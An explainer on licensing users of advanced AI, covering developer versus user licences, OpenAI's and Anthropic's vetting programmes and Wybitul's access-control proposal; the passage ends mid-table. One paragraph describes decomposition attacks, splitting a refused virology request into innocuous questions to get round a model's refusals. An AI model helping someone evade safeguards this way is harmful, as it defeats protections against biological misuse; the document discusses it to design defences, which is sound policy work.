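# Licensing access to advanced AI: who would certify users, and how far industry would control the certifiers

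## What licensing access to AI means

Licensing access to AI means requiring people or organisations to have permission before they use a particular AI model or a particular ability of that model. Anyone with an account can use most models. A few of the most capable ones require permission, mainly because they are good at tasks that are as useful to criminals as to the people who defend against them, such as finding security flaws in software. This kind of ability is called a dual-use capability.

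At the end of 2026, permission to use an advanced AI model usually comes from the company that made it. Some people would prefer that it came from a government agency or from a body independent of both government and the company, and others think nobody should grant it. The subject is confusing because most proposals called "AI licensing" since 2023 would have licensed the companies that build AI, not the people who use it.

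### Developer, release and user

In April 2026, the US company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone who knew of the flaw could crash a machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed it, but someone else who found the flaw might have kept it secret and used it.

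A government worried about such a model could forbid Anthropic to train it without a developer licence, and grant the licence only after inspecting the company's security and its plans for testing. It could instead allow the training but require approval before release, once officials have seen what the finished model can do. This approval is also a kind of developer licence, since the company holds it, but it covers one model rather than the firm. Or the government could require no licence of Anthropic and instead require every bank, hospital or freelance researcher to hold a permit, called a user licence, before using the model. Private companies can require user licences too.

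Much of the policy literature does not extend licensing to users. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Gregory Smith (2024) divided the development of an advanced model into acquiring the hardware, training the model and deploying it, and showed how each stage could be licensed. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would need one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it to customers, who would not need a licence themselves.

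Whether that is a gap depends on where the danger comes from. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a programmer who plans to fix the code or from someone looking for a way to break in. Testing before release cannot separate the two, because they make the same request and the same answer is useful to both. A regulator who controls only the release must therefore give the ability to both people or to neither.

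Anthropic now avoids that choice by selling the same underlying model as two products, which it describes in *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 is for general release and has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to security teams and life scientists whom the company has vetted.

A user licence requires someone to control users' access to the model. Nobody does this for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft*, pointed out that people who give such models away could hardly comply with a duty to check their customers. A developer licence could still restrict these models, but only before they are published.

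The categories also overlap. Stanford Law School's *Licensing Powerful and Complex AI* proposes a licence "to develop-and-operate", under which a hospital that ran an unlicensed diagnostic system would more easily incur liability than avoid it. When the US government briefly restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the licence requirement fell on the company, but the user's nationality determined whether it applied.

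### Registration, certification, licences and KYC

The vocabulary of AI licensing comes from occupational regulation and banking. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for US states, classifies the ways of regulating an occupation by what a person may not do without the credential. Registration records a person's name on a list, certification restricts who may use a title, and a licence restricts who may do the work. Know your customer (KYC), the term from banking, puts the duty on the seller. The FDIC (2024), a US bank regulator, expects banks to have procedures that let them form a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity.

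| | What the person does | What the decider can refuse | What the person loses on withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Gives a name, an address and the services offered | Very little, since nobody asks for proof of training | A place on the list, which the work requires |
| Certification | Chooses to meet a standard | The title | The title, but not the right to work |
| Licence | Meets a standard before starting | The work and the title | Both |
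| KYC | Proves identity to a seller | The sale or the account | That seller's service |

A scheme's official name is a poor guide to which of these it is. The National Governors Association notes that a "certified nurse aide" in the United States generally cannot work in a nursing facility without the certificate, which makes the certificate a licence. AI companies similarly speak of "verification" and "trusted access", but an applicant who fails the check does not get the capability, so for that product the check works as a licence. It is weaker than a medical licence in one respect, because a researcher turned down by one AI company can apply to another, while a doctor who loses a state licence may not practise anywhere in that state.

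A state may also let a private association examine people on its behalf, which the guide calls state-approved certification. Most American doctors hold both a state licence and a certificate from a specialist board. The body that judges competence can therefore be different from the body that can exclude someone, which matters for AI because the expertise and the legal power belong to different organisations.

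Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are narrower than a licence, though people often confuse the two. A bank that follows KYC rules identifies the customer, builds a risk profile and monitors transactions, but it does not assess whether the customer handles money well. Similarly, an AI company that checked only passports would not learn whether a user could handle a dangerous tool safely, though it would know whom to cut off after an abuse.

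Nebraska's code, which the governors' guide quotes, names four conditions that justify a full licence: the potential harm is serious enough, practitioners work too independently for close supervision, the licensed work is easy to tell apart from other work, and it is not mostly something the general public does anyway. Advanced AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Mythos clearly has the potential for harm. But a user of a hosted model is easier to supervise than a surgeon, since the company can keep a record of everything typed; Anthropic by default retains data from its Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. The third condition is hard to meet because looking for a flaw to fix involves the same work as looking for one to exploit until quite late in the process.

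### Conflict of interest, capture and the revolving door

Three more terms describe what can go wrong with whoever does the certifying.

A conflict of interest exists when someone with a duty to judge fairly also stands to gain from a particular judgement, even if the prospect of gain doesn't influence them. A certifier that depends on applicants' fees has one, and so does an AI company deciding whether a competitor's engineers may use its best model.

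Regulatory capture means steering regulation towards the interests of the regulated and away from the public's. In AI, as Kahn described it, people worry that large corporations will shape the rules to suit their business and use licensing requirements to keep competitors out.

The revolving door is the movement of staff between regulators and the companies they regulate. An official may go easy on a firm that could later hire them, or may have learned to see the problem as the firm does. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which officials who leave may not work for a firm they regulated, or those who come from a firm may not decide matters affecting it.

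### From licensing companies to vetting users

The first prominent calls for licences came from AI companies. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away" (Cheddar, *ChatGPT's Chief Testifies Before Congress*). One senator suggested that Altman might run the agency. He declined and offered to send a list of qualified candidates. Kahn reported that the exchange drew derision on social media from people who thought the lawmakers too deferential.

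Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, endorsed the idea and added detail. In *Governing AI*, its president, Brad Smith (2023), proposed a new agency to license a small class of "highly capable" models and the data centres that run them. Developers would give notice of large training runs, assess the risks and submit their models to internal and external testers. At first, the amount of computing used in training would determine which models needed a licence, but a test of actual capabilities would later replace that measure. For "sensitive uses", a KYC rule would require whichever company dealt directly with a customer to know who that customer was. Smith left open who should collect and keep the data, and he did not propose that users sit an exam or apply to the agency.

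In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for a law. The text, which is on the U.S. Senate website, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop advanced general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as face recognition. To hold a licence, companies would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents, and the body could audit applicants. The senators also wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to prevent regulatory capture and the revolving door. In WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), Anna Lenhart, a researcher and former IBM ethics lead, welcomed the framework but doubted that one body could know enough to oversee AI in fields as different as housing and self-driving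 cars. Congress did not make the framework law, and AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as a proposal.

Proposals to license the user were rarer. The fullest is the "AI driver's licence", which Joshua W summarised on the web forum LessWrong. Users of advanced systems would need minimal technical and ethical training. An international standards organisation would define the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would enforce them with audits and penalties. A commenter on *The AI Driver's Licence* replied that committees and pressure groups would end up writing the test, and that the licence would do more to block competition than to make anyone safer.

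Industry enthusiasm for developer licences then faded. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

Vetting of users began in 2026 without a new law. The models had become so good at breaking into software that companies started withholding some abilities and granting them by application. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. In June, the US government issued an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for choosing "trusted partners" to receive the strongest models early. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that it should not be read as authorising a mandatory licence to develop or release a model, but that clause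 does not mention licences for users. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went further and required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving foreigners access to two models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this step unprecedented. The department dropped the requirement about three weeks later, according to DW.

| Date | Event |
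|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Altman asks the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems |
| 25 May 2023 | Microsoft calls for licences for models and data centres, and for KYC |
| September 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley publish their framework for licensing developers |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI begins vetting users for cybersecurity work |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
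| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on early access for trusted partners |
| 12–30 June 2026 | The Commerce Department imposes, loosens and withdraws export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 6 October 2026 | Anthropic opens a wider vetting programme with three tiers of access |

### Who should decide

There are five options for who acts as certifier and decides whether a user qualifies. AI companies do it now. A government agency could take over, or the industry could found a common body, such as its planned Standards Authority. A fourth option is an independent organisation with no models to sell. The fifth is to have no certifier and let the law deal with misuse after it happens. This last approach is already partly in place, because the June order, as published in the Federal Register, also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people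 who use AI to break into computers.

Supporters of these options disagree partly about values, such as how much privacy a user should give up for access. But much of the dispute is about three questions that evidence can help answer.

One question is whether certifying users prevents misuse at all. If an attacker can borrow a vetted colleague's account or download a similarly capable open-weight model, vetting mostly burdens honest people, and it matters much less who certifies them.

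Another question is whether regulators hired from industry favour industry. Gregory Smith observed in 2024 that expertise in machine learning was concentrated in companies and universities but lacking in the federal government. An agency that wanted competent examiners would have to recruit many of them from the firms whose products and customers it would judge.

The third is what happens when companies help write the rules. Microsoft offered in 2023 to help governments set the threshold above which a model would need a licence. It had knowledge that officials lacked and a commercial interest in where the threshold was set.

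## The case for licensing users

The argument for licensing the users of powerful AI has the same shape as the argument for licensing surgeons or pilots. Its supporters would put it roughly like this:

1. Some abilities of AI models can cause grave harm.
2. Whether they do depends largely on who is using them.
3. Somebody can check, at a reasonable cost, whether a person is fit to use them.
4. A person should therefore pass the check before getting access.

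This argument requires only that a few models can do things like finding the flaw in OpenBSD, not that AI in general is dangerous.

The case for licensing looks strongest when compared with the alternative, which is to give a dangerous ability to everyone or to no one. Making an honest person wait for a licence also does less harm than giving an attacker access by mistake. The honest person loses some hours or weeks, while the attacker may do irreversible damage.

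The argument leaves the meaning of "fit" open. People can be unfit because they don't know what they are doing, or because they are competent but mean harm. Proposals for user licences differ in which group they target, and a check that catches one may miss the other.

### The AI driver's licence

The most detailed proposal is *The AI Driver's Licence*, written when OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the strongest models and before companies began vetting users for cybersecurity work. It starts from four catastrophic risks: malicious use, a race between developers, organisational failures (catastrophic accidents that come from human error), and AI systems that escape control. According to the paper, a licence would do most about malicious use and organisational failures. It would not make the models themselves behave safely, and the paper presents it as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

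They want the licence to cover only models that could seriously threaten society, but they borrow the "high-risk" category from the EU's AI Act to give lawmakers something definite. The Act sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. The European Commission's web page summarising the law, *AI Act*, includes in this category software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers. A recruiter with a modest CV-sorting tool would therefore need a licence, while a programmer who asked a powerful general-purpose model to hunt for security flaws might not. The authors say the choice of category needs another look. The category fits their argument badly, since an unfair CV-sorter is often unfair whoever uses it.

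To get the licence, a person would prove their identity, take a course on using advanced AI safely and ethically, and pass an exam, all online. The whole process would take an estimated five to twelve hours. The fee would be low, perhaps with governments paying at first, so that people on small incomes could get a licence and fewer people would try to get round the system. One licence would cover every advanced model, and it would be permanent unless new models made the training out of date. Companies offering these models would have to check that each customer held a licence, and would face penalties if they did not.

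The exam has a precedent in medical research. PhysioNet, a data repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shares its patient records only with researchers who have passed an online ethics course from CITI, a training provider. The course takes about five hours, and the government is not involved in it.

The paper also gives reasons for dividing the work between an international standards body, independent issuers and government auditors. If each government drafted its own requirements, they would duplicate work and end up with different exams. Independent issuers could move faster and more cheaply than civil servants, and the paper expects that "the most convenient and cheap licences will be most successful". But the most convenient exam is likely to be the easiest, so the system would depend heavily on the auditors to maintain standards.

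The proposal gives less detail about how the rules would be drafted. If a government took on the job, it would set up a task force to consult experts. The preferred option is an international organisation, and the proposal names two as models. One is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standards several countries have written into their laws on medical devices. The other is the USB Implementers Forum, an association of electronics companies whose connector the EU later made compulsory for phones. The forum is the closest example in the proposal to an industry coalition that writes the rules. Former executives of AI companies have no role in the proposal.

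The paper cautions against leaving licensing to industry, citing the economist Chang Ma, who argues that self-regulation works best where officials know far less than the firms do. He thinks that in technology, the firms' market power and the harm they can do to outsiders outweigh their advantage in knowledge, so government should have more of the control.

### Access in three tiers

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose checking users more strictly as models become more powerful, rather than requiring the same licence for every advanced model. They want to avoid both giving everyone immediate access to each gain in capability and denying people harmless systems out of fear of the strongest ones.

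| Tier | Users | Capability | Conditions of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI for Learning | Students, teachers, trainees and the general public | Deliberately limited; often a small model | Almost none; people may use it anonymously and download it |
| 2: AI for Exploration | Researchers, developers, businesses and advanced learners | Substantial, but below the frontier | Terms of use at the lower end; registration, proof of identity and monitoring at the upper end |
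| 3: Full-Scale Frontier AI | Vetted organisations with a legitimate need, for example in defence, aviation or finance; vetted researchers and auditors | At or near the frontier, up to a ceiling that no developer should pass | Access through a controlled service, with identity checks, full records and the power to cut users off; no public downloads |

A regulating body would place each model by scoring it from 1 to 3 on four scales: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the stakes in the field where people use it (D), and a combined measure of its declared purpose and demonstrated safety (S). The highest score decides the tier, T:

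T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A program offered as a tutor for schoolchildren would belong in Tier 1 based on its declared purpose. But if tests show that it can give serious help with a biological or cyber attack, it goes into Tier 3, because a harmless purpose cannot lower the tier set by its capability. Autonomy can also raise a system's tier. Toh and Jain grade it from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change how it runs, and they would push systems at levels 3 and 4 towards the top tier.

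They then limit how widely anyone may offer the model. The breadth of access, X, runs from 0, where nobody has it, to 1, where anybody can download it anonymously, and it must stay below a cap:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

The cap B falls, or at least never rises, as capability, autonomy or the stakes go up. Better evidence of safety can raise it.

All four of these variables describe the model rather than the user, although the case for licensing users depends on the claim that harm varies with the person. The framework deals with users only in the conditions attached to each tier, which the paper covers in much less detail. Toh and Jain require Tier 3 users to have a legitimate need and to answer to a responsible organisation, but they set no exam and do not explain what a vetting officer should look for or what should count against an applicant. They rely mostly on tracing misuse to a named user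 and cutting that user off. This may deter people who have something to lose, but the evidence against a user appears only once the misuse has begun.

Toh and Jain would have independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers. They accept that the scheme would put the strongest AI in fewer hands, which raises objections about liberty and equality.

### Licences against mistakes

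In *Do we need "licence" to use AI chatbots like ChatGPT?*, an opinion piece for Gulf News, Hussam Al Hamadi worries that people who use chatbots believe false answers, give away private information and pass off the output as their own work. Al Hamadi, who directs a master's programme in cybersecurity at the University of Dubai, recalls that in 2023 Google's chatbot, Bard, wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first image of a planet outside the solar system. Someone who had learned to check a chatbot's claims would be less likely to repeat such a mistake.

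Another of his examples supports licensing less well. Researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl got inappropriate sexual advice from Snapchat's chatbot. The obvious remedy is to change the chatbot or keep children off it, rather than train them to use it. Al Hamadi concedes at the end that an official licence might not be necessary for every user and that optional courses could be enough. But an optional course leads at most to a certificate, since people could use AI without taking it.

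He is probably right to concede this. A person who trusts a wrong answer about a telescope mostly harms themselves, and the argument for a licence was about grave harm. Competence matters more when people use AI agents, since an agent with access to a company's systems can hurt people who never chose to use it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues for training on these grounds, because people who hand tasks to agents or supervise them need to judge what the agents can do and recognise how they fail. It suggests that rules for particular professions, such as medicine or law, or for individual institutions should set the limits of delegation and the level of certification required.

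European law already requires some competence, but it puts the duty on organisations. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). A wider duty, set out in the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, requires organisations to "take measures to support" ordinary employees' understanding of AI. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes this as a relaxation of a stricter duty.

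Neither rule requires the individual to hold a licence. The EU is also preparing an AI-literacy certificate for 15-year-olds, according to Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026), but it would be a school qualification, not a condition for using AI. Sharma (2025) argues for compulsory licences in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, but for the engineers who build commercial AI products.

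### Driving, amateur radio and controlled drugs

Supporters of user licences often point out that societies already license people to do dangerous things. The comparison is fair, but existing licences vary widely in what they test.

| Permission | What the applicant must show | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car in the UK | Knowledge of the rules, adequate eyesight and safe driving on the road | A government agency | Fines, loss of the licence or prison |
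| Running an amateur radio station in the US | Knowledge of the rules, electronics and radio safety | Volunteer radio amateurs, under the Federal Communications Commission | Warnings, fines or loss of the licence |
| Prescribing controlled drugs in the US | Medical qualifications, a state licence and an acceptable record | State medical boards and the Drug Enforcement Administration | Loss of permission to prescribe or practise; prison for supplying drugs without a medical purpose |
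| Buying a gun in Switzerland | No criminal record and no sign of being a threat | The police | Fines, loss of the permit or prison |

A driving examiner watches the candidate drive, but an online course in AI ethics has no equivalent practical test. The course is also far quicker. *The AI Driver's Licence* estimates that getting a British driving licence takes three to six months and costs about $2,000, which makes it a much more demanding check than the AI licence named after it. The AI exam could be made more practical by having candidates supervise an AI agent that has been set up to go wrong, but that would take longer and cost more.

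Amateur radio is closer to the proposal. The entry-level American exam consists of 35 multiple-choice questions from a published list, and people who pass harder exams may use more frequencies. Users can earn wider access by showing what they know, which Toh and Jain's tiers do not allow for. Radio amateurs' own organisations draft the questions and supply the examiners under a government agency's rules. Industry exams for brokers in the United States divide the work in a similar way.

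But a careless radio operator usually causes interference that other people can hear, and an operator must transmit an identifying call sign at least every ten minutes. A person who uses AI to look for security flaws leaves no such public signal. The company that hosts the model can keep records, but an attacker's records may look the same as an honest researcher's.

Controlled drugs are the best match for the danger of advanced AI, since the same opioid can relieve pain or kill. American law uses several checks on who can prescribe them. A state medical board decides whether a doctor is competent to practise, and the Drug Enforcement Administration separately decides whether the doctor may prescribe controlled drugs, which it can refuse to someone with a drug conviction. Since 2023 the agency has also required most prescribers to have completed eight hours of training on addiction, which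 is about as long as the proposed AI course but comes on top of years of medical school. Its permission covers only prescriptions with a legitimate medical purpose, the doctor must renew it every three years, and a pharmacist can refuse to fill a suspicious prescription.

An AI licence that followed this pattern would be expensive and tied to the holder's job. It might suit a few thousand security researchers or biologists, but requiring one for everyone who uses a chatbot would make little sense.

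### What an exam cannot show

Even the strict system for controlled drugs has failed badly. Harold Shipman, a British family doctor, was fully qualified, yet a public inquiry concluded that he had killed 215 of his patients, mostly with injections of diamorphine (medical heroin). His exams had tested his ability to use such drugs safely and could not have detected an intention to misuse them. His record did contain a warning, a 1976 conviction for forging prescriptions to get another opioid for himself, but the offence suggested addiction rather than murder, and the medical regulator let him go on practising.

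A competence test shows whether a person knows how to avoid an accident, while a background check shows whether they have done something that makes future harm more likely. Neither reveals what the person intends to do, and the background check will miss anyone who has not yet been caught. It also doesn't measure skill, so a bank's systems manager with a spotless record could still give an AI agent too much freedom and bring down the payment system.

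*The AI Driver's Licence* aims to prevent malicious use but relies on an exam. This is a serious problem because a twelve-hour course is unlikely to deter a criminal group planning to extort money from a hospital. The paper considers background checks, reports that such checks for gun buyers in the United States are associated with a 15% drop in homicides, and accepts that similar reasoning could apply to AI. It nevertheless rejects them because they would cost more, take longer and make the policy less popular.

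The paper's own comparisons weaken its case for an exam that nearly anyone can pass. To defend a single licence for all advanced models, it quotes research which found that the most effective American gun laws regulate who may have a gun rather than what kind. But an exam that nearly everyone passes does little to regulate who has access. The Swiss gun permit in the comparison requires a background check and no safety training, the opposite of what the paper proposes for AI. By the paper's figures, the permit costs the applicant about $56, so the fee need not be an obstacle, although the process takes weeks to months.

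The proposal would still help against malicious use. Applicants would have to prove who they are, so investigators could consult a register of licence holders after an attack, and some people might behave better knowing their names were on it. The proposal mentions the register as a benefit, but it includes no procedure for revoking the licence of someone who misuses a model, and the licence is meant to be permanent. Drivers, radio amateurs and doctors can all lose their licences, which gives even those with bad intentions a reason to obey the rules.

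A better policy would match the check to the danger. People who supervise powerful agents would take a practical test. People who want help finding security flaws or designing viruses would have to pass a background check and show why they need that help, and they would lose access if they abused it. Such checks would at least address the right risks, but whether they reduce harm in practice is an empirical question.

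The exam is the cheap part of a licensing scheme, but it guards against accidents, and the harms that make people want a licence for cybersecurity and biology are mostly deliberate. This makes it harder to claim that users can be checked at a reasonable cost. A supporter can answer that few people need those abilities, so a thorough check on each of them is affordable. That is a good answer, but accepting it means giving up the idea of a quick online licence for everyone who uses advanced AI.

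## AI companies as certifiers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetting people who do security work, on 5 February 2026. The company expected the automatic filters it had added to detect suspicious requests to hinder some honest security work. People who proved their identity would meet fewer refusals, and security teams that needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only scheme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for defenders.

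In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less, which could look for flaws in a program without seeing its source code. OpenAI said it was scaling up to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, but gave no count of members or refusals. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating organisations. Eight were banks or investment firms, and the other nine sold technology or security. None was a hospital, electricity supplier or telephone network. OpenAI also gave the model to government evaluators in the United States and Britain.

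### One application, step by step

Suppose a freelance programmer maintains free software that hospitals use and wants an OpenAI model to search it for flaws. She would apply to the same programme, which OpenAI now calls Daybreak.

She must be at least 18, live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme and have a paid account. She also needs a physical security key, a small device that proves she is the one signing in. A passkey saved on her phone doesn't count. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to meet this requirement or lose access. The rule is sensible because a thief who took over a vetted account would get its privileges too.

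The next step is an identity check. According to the news site Biometric Update, it runs through a company called Persona and includes a government ID, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and signals such as the health of her device.

OpenAI then decides whether her work is defensive. It may ask about her organisation, its security skills and the tasks she has in mind. OpenAI says it weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The published procedure mentions no exam or criminal-record search, so it is closer to a bank's know-your-customer check than to the licence a doctor needs to prescribe opioids.

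If she passes, OpenAI assigns her a tier. The percentages below, from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), measure how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Level | Who can apply | What changes | Advanced requests completed, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Nothing | 1.5% |
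| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Looser filters on some general models | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Models trained for security work | 95.0% |

Blue barely changes the figure because the general model refuses most of these requests even without the filters. It helps more with routine work. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for code that demonstrates a publicly known flaw. The standard model refuses, and the model for vetted users writes it. When the user asks for a test against a live website, the model for vetted users also refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model at the time, builds the attack and runs it successfully on a test machine.

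As an individual, the programmer can apply only for Blue. Companies can apply for the tier that allows advanced research, but freelancers generally cannot, even with an excellent record. OpenAI has made a few exceptions. Blue also doesn't loosen the filters on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship.

Once approved, she switches Daybreak on for the requests that need it, and OpenAI monitors her use. The remaining safeguards block activities such as stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. Customers who want OpenAI to keep none of their data need separate permission, because that would make monitoring harder.

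She can lose access without misusing anything. If she no longer has a qualifying key on her account, OpenAI may withdraw its approval, and she would have to reapply with no guarantee of success. The terms for organisations are broader, as the contract that came with their application form in August let OpenAI suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund.

An applicant who fails verification may get another attempt, but support staff cannot overturn the result or explain which check went wrong. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, an applicant reported passing the ID check but still being refused. The applicant suspected a software fault and said Anthropic's equivalent programme had approved them instantly. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since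 April switched to a new account on support staff's advice and got the same refusal.

Two complaints are too few to show how common the problem is, but OpenAI acknowledges that it removed some individuals' access because of its own technical error. It told them to reapply and didn't promise to restore their access. A doctor whose licence was cancelled by mistake would expect the medical board to reinstate it.

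All this fits poorly with OpenAI's statement in April that it wanted "clear, objective criteria" and did not think it appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Whether someone would strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem is a matter of judgement, unlike whether they have a valid passport, and OpenAI makes that judgement centrally.

### Anthropic's programmes

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, it began by inviting organisations to use the model. It invited partners in Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose them for the importance of their software, which made sense when the aim was to fix the most widely used programs before someone else found their flaws.

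A second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, took applications from security professionals. Anthropic reorganised it into three tiers in October (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). All three include Mythos 5.1, whereas OpenAI keeps its specialised models for its upper tier. Anthropic invites "qualifying" professionals to apply for the tier that suits their work, but its announcement does not describe an appeal for rejected applicants.

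Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives eligible organisations specialised access for biology. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) reports that approval lasts a year, or about six months for high-risk work. An expiry date is an advantage over the permanent licence in *The AI Driver's Licence* because Anthropic has to reassess each organisation. Lavinda also reports that the terms divide responsibility for use between Anthropic and the recipient.

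OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology. Only selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company are eligible, and they request the application form from their account representative. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety controls, security and intended use. It still blocks answers associated with weapons.

### Linking users to answers

Vetting is only one of the protections AI companies plan to use. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that a developer first test whether a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, the developer would train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor for misuse, protect the trained parameters from theft and restrict access to vetted groups and uses. The developer needs all of these protections because each can fail. For instance,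 a vetted user may turn out to be malicious, and a thief who copies the parameters avoids vetting.

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) works out how the access restrictions might operate. He starts with decomposition attacks. A model will refuse to explain how to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system, but an attacker can instead ask a series of ordinary questions that a student might ask, such as which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise.

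Wybitul's system would refuse these ambiguous questions by default and answer them for people with the right credentials:

1. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by field and risk.
2. The company attaches a check to each category. In his example, basic biology needs none, gene-editing protocols need proof of identity, and questions about viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate.
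3. While the model is answering, the system detects which category the answer belongs to.
4. If the user lacks the credential, the system refuses and names the check that would unlock the answer. When it is unsure of the category, it may allow the answer but log it for review.

The third step is the hard one. A company could train a separate model for each combination of permissions, which would be secure but might require dozens of models. It could use an outside filter, which is practical but may miss things if it is less capable than the model. Wybitul's own idea is to concentrate each kind of sensitive knowledge in a separate module of the model and check the user's credentials whenever that module switches on. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge. The idea is attractive, but he presents it as a theory he has not tested.

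OpenAI already uses simple versions of the first two methods. Red provides separate models and Blue loosens the filters, but each tier covers a wide range of security work. Under Wybitul's scheme, someone who analyses malware could get help only with that, so a mistaken approval would do less damage.

He argues that a company can introduce such checks without making anybody worse off, as long as it applies them only to requests it would otherwise refuse. Honest users could then get answers to those requests. He thinks safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough to deter most attackers, but that is a large assumption that needs to be tested against evidence of how well vetting works.

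Closing the gap that decomposition attacks exploit would burden users more, because they would need certification to get answers they now get without it. Wybitul estimates that a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. That share is small, but the burden would fall almost entirely on people who work with pathogens. He also accepts that some countries don't issue the certificates his scheme would rely on, and that linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance.

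If companies relied on outside certificates, they would have less to decide. For example, a biosafety authority would judge a scientist's competence, and the company would only enforce the result.

### An award is not permission

An AI company may approve a user whose employer has not agreed. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, studied this using ten programmes that give researchers access to AI, six of them run by AI companies. Most offered free seats, credits or computing time rather than restricted abilities, so the study is only indirectly relevant to vetting dangerous uses.

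Lavinda saved the programmes' public terms on 19 September 2026 and had them coded in two independent AI-assisted passes. The passes found only three hidden extra requirements for institutions in total, although Lavinda had initially suspected programmes of concealing them. Nine programmes stated who could apply, but six did not say how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of whether anyone used it or what resulted.

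In eight or nine of the ten programmes, depending on the classification pass, the terms did not establish that a researcher could start the intended work without further permission from an institution. This is the study's central finding but one of its least reliable, because the two passes agreed on the exact classification for only five programmes. It shows that the terms are unclear, but not that they hold researchers up in practice.

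Lavinda traced her own award, a workspace for 25 people, to see how someone might get stuck. Her university's policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked whether her team could use the workspace with public data, and received an automated ticket. She had no decision after 18 days, and still had none when the paper appeared.

A single case in which the researcher was also the applicant doesn't show how often this happens, but it makes the companies' totals harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted seats, and Lavinda's workspace would count as awarded even if her team never used it. For restricted abilities, a second check may be worth the delay, because a university knows things about its staff and laboratories that an AI company can't learn from a passport.

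### Five questions for OpenAI

Aspen Digital published a proposal by four Comcast employees for "Responsible Advanced Access", which they model on the way security researchers disclose flaws. Researchers once published flaws without warning, and companies sometimes denied the flaws or treated the researchers as criminals. Shared rules later gave companies time to fix a flaw before the public heard about it, and protected researchers who acted in good faith.

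The paper calls for equally public rules for early access to AI models with strong cyber capabilities, and lists five questions the rules should answer. OpenAI's programme answers the first three better than the last two.

| Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | It publishes basic requirements and a list of factors, but no threshold for approval |
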